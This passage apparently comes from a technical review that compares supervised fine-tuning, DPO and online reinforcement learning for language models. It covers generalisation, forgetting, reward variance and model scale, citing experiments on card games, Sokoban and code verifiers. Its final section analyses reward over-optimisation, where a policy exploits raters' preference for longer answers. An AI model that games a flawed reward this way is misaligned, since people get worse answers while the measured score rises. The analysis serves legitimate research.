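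Swamy and colleagues could therefore answer that the theorem avoids the difficult value function only by allowing a small margin, whereas training on the Bradley-Terry loss keeps increasing the margin. In the chat experiments, the final training loss was below 0.04. If the margin were the same for every pair, that loss would require a margin of at least 3.2, or 320 times $\beta$. They could add that the Hamiltonian-cycle test used only one amount of data, at which both rewards were close to perfect. If the two rewards need different numbers of comparisons, the difference would appear at 50 or 100 examples.

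However, the implicit reward was almost perfectly accurate on new graphs after training on 1,000 comparisons, which is not many for learning a hard value function. Either the network didn't have to learn that function, or it could learn it from little data. The sparse-reward separation proved by Shi and colleagues doesn't settle the question for ordinary networks because, as Razin and colleagues object, it requires unusual reward models and a fitting method tailored to the true reward.

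The two accounts could both be true. Swamy and colleagues have to explain why networks find simple rewards easily, and pretrained representations that group answers by meaning would explain it. A rule such as "agreement is good" is simple for a model that reads the finished answer, but long for one that has to store it word by word.

The two explanations disagree most about one-token answers. The simple-reward hypothesis predicts that an explicit reward has no advantage in this case. Theorem 2 implies that this is where the implicit reward does worst, provided the test answers use new words. Online training had almost no advantage in Swamy and colleagues' two-word summary test, which favours the simple-reward hypothesis. But that test measured policy quality, not reward accuracy, and did not control how many of the words were new. Comparing both kinds of reward on one-word answers, with separate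 test sets for familiar and unfamiliar words, would distinguish the explanations with little effort.

The later paper *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) adds a third possible cause. It accepts that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data but often generalise poorly, and attributes the poor generalisation to noise from dividing one final outcome among many tokens. This noise should grow with the length of the answer, whereas the disadvantage in Theorem 2 is greatest when the answer is one token long.

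## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared on language models since 2025

Many recent comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning use tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and programming, where a program can compute the reward. These comparisons differ from the setting of the equivalence theorems in several ways. The two methods often train on different data, and the tests often contain problems unlike those in training. Several of the reinforcement learning runs also omit the KL penalty, so their objective doesn't target a soft-optimal policy.

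### What a checking program adds

The data-processing inequality makes RLHF's advantage puzzling only if the reward model is trained on the same comparisons that the direct method uses. Running new code against tests or having a person judge a new answer provides information from a different source. Each right-or-wrong verdict can give as much as one bit of information that no offline method has.

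If a checker only compares the model's final answer with a stored solution, anyone who has the solutions can work out its verdict on any answer. Reinforcement learning with such a checker therefore uses the same information about the problems as SFT on those solutions, but it trains on the model's own outputs instead of the solutions.

The slogan of this debate is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks: combining four cards arithmetically to make 24, and navigating real streets. Each task had one rule for training and another for testing, and the prompt stated which one applied. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task switched from compass directions to left and right. Reinforcement learning started from an SFT checkpoint,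 and a checker returned comments as well as a score, so the model could revise its answer.

The table gives accuracy in per cent under the unseen rule.

| Task | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

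Reinforcement learning gained only 3 or 4 points on the card game. The collapse after SFT is much more striking, and missing information can't explain it, because SFT made the model worse than before.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse with Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They also ran a fake test, in which the prompt states the new rule but the scorer still applies the old one. After SFT on Sokoban, the Qwen model succeeded 93 per cent of the time in the fake test and never in the real ones. It could still solve the puzzle under the old rule, but it no longer followed the rule stated in the prompt, which had been the same in every training example.

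The SFT loss can't prevent this, because a policy that uses the rule and one that ignores it have the same loss if the rule never changes. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each training prompt, success under unseen names rose from zero to between 84 and 92 per cent.

To improve results on harder puzzles, Lin and colleagues added demonstrations with written-out reasoning. SFT on varied prompts with reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test. For example, the Qwen model solved 40 per cent of the largest Sokoban puzzles after SFT and 10 per cent after reinforcement learning. The clearest exception was a five-card version of the card game, where the Llama model scored 23 per cent after SFT and 37 per cent after reinforcement learning.

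This is good evidence that fixed prompts caused most of the collapse. It is weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning on each task. Their reinforcement learning baseline was also poor, with the Llama model solving only 43 per cent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, against 99 per cent after SFT with reasoning. They also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves.

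In Sokoban, the model was rewarded only for choosing the same move as the demonstration, so the reward added no information about good moves beyond the demonstrations. Yet when the moves were renamed, the Qwen model scored 55 to 76 per cent after reinforcement learning and zero after SFT on moves without reasoning. Most of this difference probably comes from reasoning before answering, since the model scored 22 to 80 per cent on the same tests after SFT on reasoning, with the prompts still fixed.

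### Giving SFT as many answers

Reinforcement learning usually trains on several answers to each problem, while SFT often trains on one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues removed that difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks from other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese-language exams. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), sampling eight answers to each problem and rewarding each answer according to how far its score was above or below the average of the eight.

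The model averaged 33.8 on the twelve benchmarks before training and 43.8 after GRPO. SFT's results depended on who wrote the solutions and how many there were.

| Source of the SFT solutions | One per problem | As many as GRPO sampled |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model, Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90 per cent GRPO-trained, 10 per cent larger model | 38.7 | 44.4 |

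Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise even better than reinforcement learning, but their results are more safely read as a tie. The 0.6-point lead is too small to support their conclusion, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and they didn't repeat the training runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO 42.5.

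The theory also predicts this tie. Maximum likelihood on enough samples from a policy reproduces that policy, so SFT on the GRPO-trained model's answers should produce a model close to the GRPO-trained one. This is an easy case of claim C, because the demonstrations come from the optimised policy. The first row of the table is a better test of whether ordinary demonstrations are enough, and there SFT stayed 7 points behind GRPO even with an equal number of answers.

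When Hou and colleagues trained for several passes on fewer distinct solutions, using about the same total compute, the general score fell, so extra compute doesn't explain why the larger datasets helped. Although 71 per cent of the solutions in the larger datasets ended in a wrong answer, Hou and colleagues suggest that these solutions still contain correct steps worth imitating.

They also propose that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare methods for solving problems. They prove that SFT of a one-layer transformer generalises to methods that make up a large enough share of the training data. But this theorem doesn't explain the effect of dataset size, because drawing more solutions from the same source adds examples of a rare method without changing its expected share.

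Formatting errors may also explain much of the apparent failure to generalise after SFT. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 45.7 after GRPO and 1.1 after SFT on one solution per problem from the larger model. Guessing would score about 10, so the SFT model must usually have failed to give its answer in a form the scorer could read. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70 per cent of the gap between those two models.

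GRPO also selects its training problems automatically. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 99 per cent of the time gets all eight answers right 92 per cent of the time, so easy problems mostly drop out of training, as do problems that are far too hard. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap in vision-language models by filtering SFT data in a similar way. Hou and colleagues found some support for this in text, where dropping the problems that GRPO had never solved cut the SFT dataset to about 10,000 solutions and improved the general score.

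### Average success and average log success

Even with the same checker and the same samples, likelihood and expected reward can favour different policies. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a policy solves problem $x$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two objectives:

$$J_{\text{RL}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)\big],\qquad J_{\text{ML}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(x)\big],\qquad \log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

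The first term of the series is $p-1$, so ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a first-order approximation to the log-likelihood of success. The gradient of the full log-likelihood has an extra factor of $1/p$, which gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves.

A policy that solves every problem is optimal for both objectives. The objectives favor different policies when no available policy can do that. Suppose a small network can either solve one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, or solve both 45 per cent of the time. The first option has the higher average success (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average log success ($-0.80$ against $-1.20$).

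The likelihood also has a simple supervised form:

$$\nabla\log p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ is correct}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average direction of an SFT step on the model's own correct answers. SFT on freshly sampled correct answers is therefore exact maximum likelihood training for solving the problem, as long as each problem has equal weight regardless of how many correct answers it has. With $N$ samples per problem, averaging over the correct samples instead of all samples gives the gradient of the first $N$ terms of the series. In mathematical reasoning, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method is up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO at turning extra test-time samples into correct answers.

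### Many policies with the same score

When the reward is 1 for any correct answer and there is no KL penalty, many policies are optimal. They can behave very differently on other tasks, and the course of training determines which one a developer gets.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied how much a model forgets while it learns something new. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they ran SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings and compared models that did equally well on the new task. GRPO hardly changed performance on unrelated benchmarks, while SFT lowered it substantially.

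They then found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, whichever method had trained them. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes predicted forgetting consistently.

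To establish the cause, they built a toy problem in which a small network is given a handwritten digit and may name any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much of that ability it lost. The same curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The toy problem also let them calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's original behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

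The distribution that a model learns seems to matter more than the algorithm used to learn it. The closest perfectly correct policy is the starting policy restricted to correct answers, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. This is also the limit of the soft-optimal policy as $\beta$ goes to zero.

Suppose a checker in the Moon example accepts both answers that begin with "No". The table compares policies that are right 99 per cent of the time. Its last column is the divergence in the RLHF penalty.

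| Policy | "Yes" | "No" | "No, it is a satellite" | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Closest policy | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gradient ascent on the success rate | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| SFT on writers who prefer the longer answer | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.54 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that policy-gradient methods converge to the closest policy. The third row shows that this doesn't always happen. When each answer has its own logit, the more common correct answer gets larger updates, and with unlimited training "No" would end up with all the probability. Reinforcement learning still ends up much nearer to the reference than SFT on these writers. If the writers had given the short answer 60 per cent of the time, SFT would have ended up nearer than reinforcement learning.

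Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning samples from the model and learns from wrong answers, and either difference could explain why the trained model stays close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two separately and found that training on the model's own samples kept the shift small with or without negative examples.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT across several tasks and model families. It then tested how recent the training samples must be. SFT on answers drawn only from the initial model was not enough, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data could reduce forgetting substantially. This agrees with the summarisation experiments, where online training performed better with samples drawn before each round began.

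### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The theorems assume that reinforcement learning reaches its optimum. Razin and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter model to test their result that training is slow when the reward gives nearly equal scores to the answers the model is likely to produce. They treated a strong public reward model as the true reward and used it to label the comparisons for training five other reward models. Some of these were trained on the policy's own answers and others on answers from an existing dataset. They also tested a reward that ranked answers in the same order as the true reward but gave them scores that were closer together.

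The table shows four of the seven rewards, after Razin and colleagues had put them all on a common scale.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the policy's answers (per cent) | Variance over those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's own answers | 66.0 | 0.630 |
| Fitted to answers from the dataset | 58.7 | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100 | 0.256 |
| True reward, squeezed | 100 | 0.111 |

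Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, a fitted model worked better than the true reward. Across the six rewards other than the true one, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Six rewards are very few for a correlation, and Razin and colleagues designed one of them to fail. With a KL penalty, squeezing the scores also moves the soft-optimal policy towards the reference, as a larger $\beta$ would, and exact optimisation would not remove this effect.

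The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no reward model was best for every language model. Two developers who use the same reward model and start from equally good policies could therefore make very different progress in the same training time.

This problem is severe with right-or-wrong rewards. If a policy solves a task with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.001 when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Lin and colleagues found that their base models had difficulty earning any reward, so they ran ten steps of SFT before reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues also needed SFT first, to make the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work. In practice the two methods are often stages of one procedure, and Jiang and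 colleagues found a growing share of hybrid pipelines among the studies from 2023 to 2025 that they surveyed.

### Does the gap close in larger models?

A larger network can represent more policies and may be easier to optimise, so the difference between offline and online training might fade with size. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested this on code verifiers, models that judge programs without running them. Each verifier was given two to five candidate programs for the same problem, wrote out its reasoning and selected one as correct. They compared offline DPO with online GRPO, with the same number of updates for each.

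The researchers ran every candidate program before training and stored the results, so the checker in GRPO only had to look up the correct choice. This comparison is more relevant to the theorems than most because GRPO received no information about the programs beyond those results.

Averaged over four test sets, models trained with DPO scored 23.27 points lower than models trained with GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and 6.65 points lower at 14 billion. The GRPO models scored 44.4 per cent at the smaller size and 80.5 per cent at the larger. Guessing would score 32.1 per cent.

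The first of these gaps is misleading because the small DPO model gave a readable final answer only 43 per cent of the time, and unreadable answers counted as wrong. Its overall score of 21.1 per cent means that it was right about 49 per cent of the time when it gave a readable answer, which is no worse than GRPO's overall score. The gap at this size could therefore come mostly from failing to finish. This doesn't prove that the DPO model judged programs equally well, since it may have finished more often on the easier lists.

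The larger DPO models didn't have this problem, so they show the trend better. At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored about the same as a partly online version of GRPO, which trailed the full version by 9.6 points. The gap between DPO and full GRPO therefore fell from around 10 points to 6.65 as the model doubled in size. The decline is modest and covers only two sizes, but it fits Tang and colleagues' finding that the gap narrowed slowly in models of up to 11 billion parameters.

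The 14-billion-parameter result also varied between test sets. On the set where the wrong programs passed at least 70 per cent of their tests, DPO scored 67.6 per cent and GRPO 66.8. GRPO's advantage came from the other sets, which included programs by stronger models and programs altered to mislead the verifier. Each GRPO step took about five times as much compute as a DPO step, so a developer might reasonably choose DPO even though GRPO still scores higher overall.

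### Flawed preferences mislead both routes

Optimising a flawed reward too hard eventually makes the results worse, a problem known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. The equivalence results imply that it should happen in direct fitting as well as in reinforcement learning.

In the Moon example, suppose the short "No" is the best answer, with a true reward of 2, and the longer answer has a true reward of 1. Raters like length, however, and choose as if the rewards were 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.80. As $\beta$ falls, the optimal policy moves away from the reference, and its true reward rises to 1.14 at $\beta=0.7$. As $\beta$ falls further, the true reward declines towards 1.00 because the policy ends up always giving the longer answer. With unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted policy, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy at every $\beta$, so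 both show this rise and decline in true reward.

Experiments on language models show over-optimisation with both reinforcement learning and direct fitting. When Razin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for long enough on a fitted reward model, the true reward levelled off early and sometimes fell. In a 2024 experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, searching too hard for the most probable summary under a DPO policy lowered the win rate. This was search at test time, not further training, but the flaw was in the implicit reward that DPO had learned without a separate reward model. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also list over-optimisation among DPO's known weaknesses.

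Jiang and colleagues describe a remedy from 2024 that combines the DPO loss with an SFT loss on samples from the base model. The SFT loss keeps the policy near its starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but doesn't fix the flaw in the preferences.
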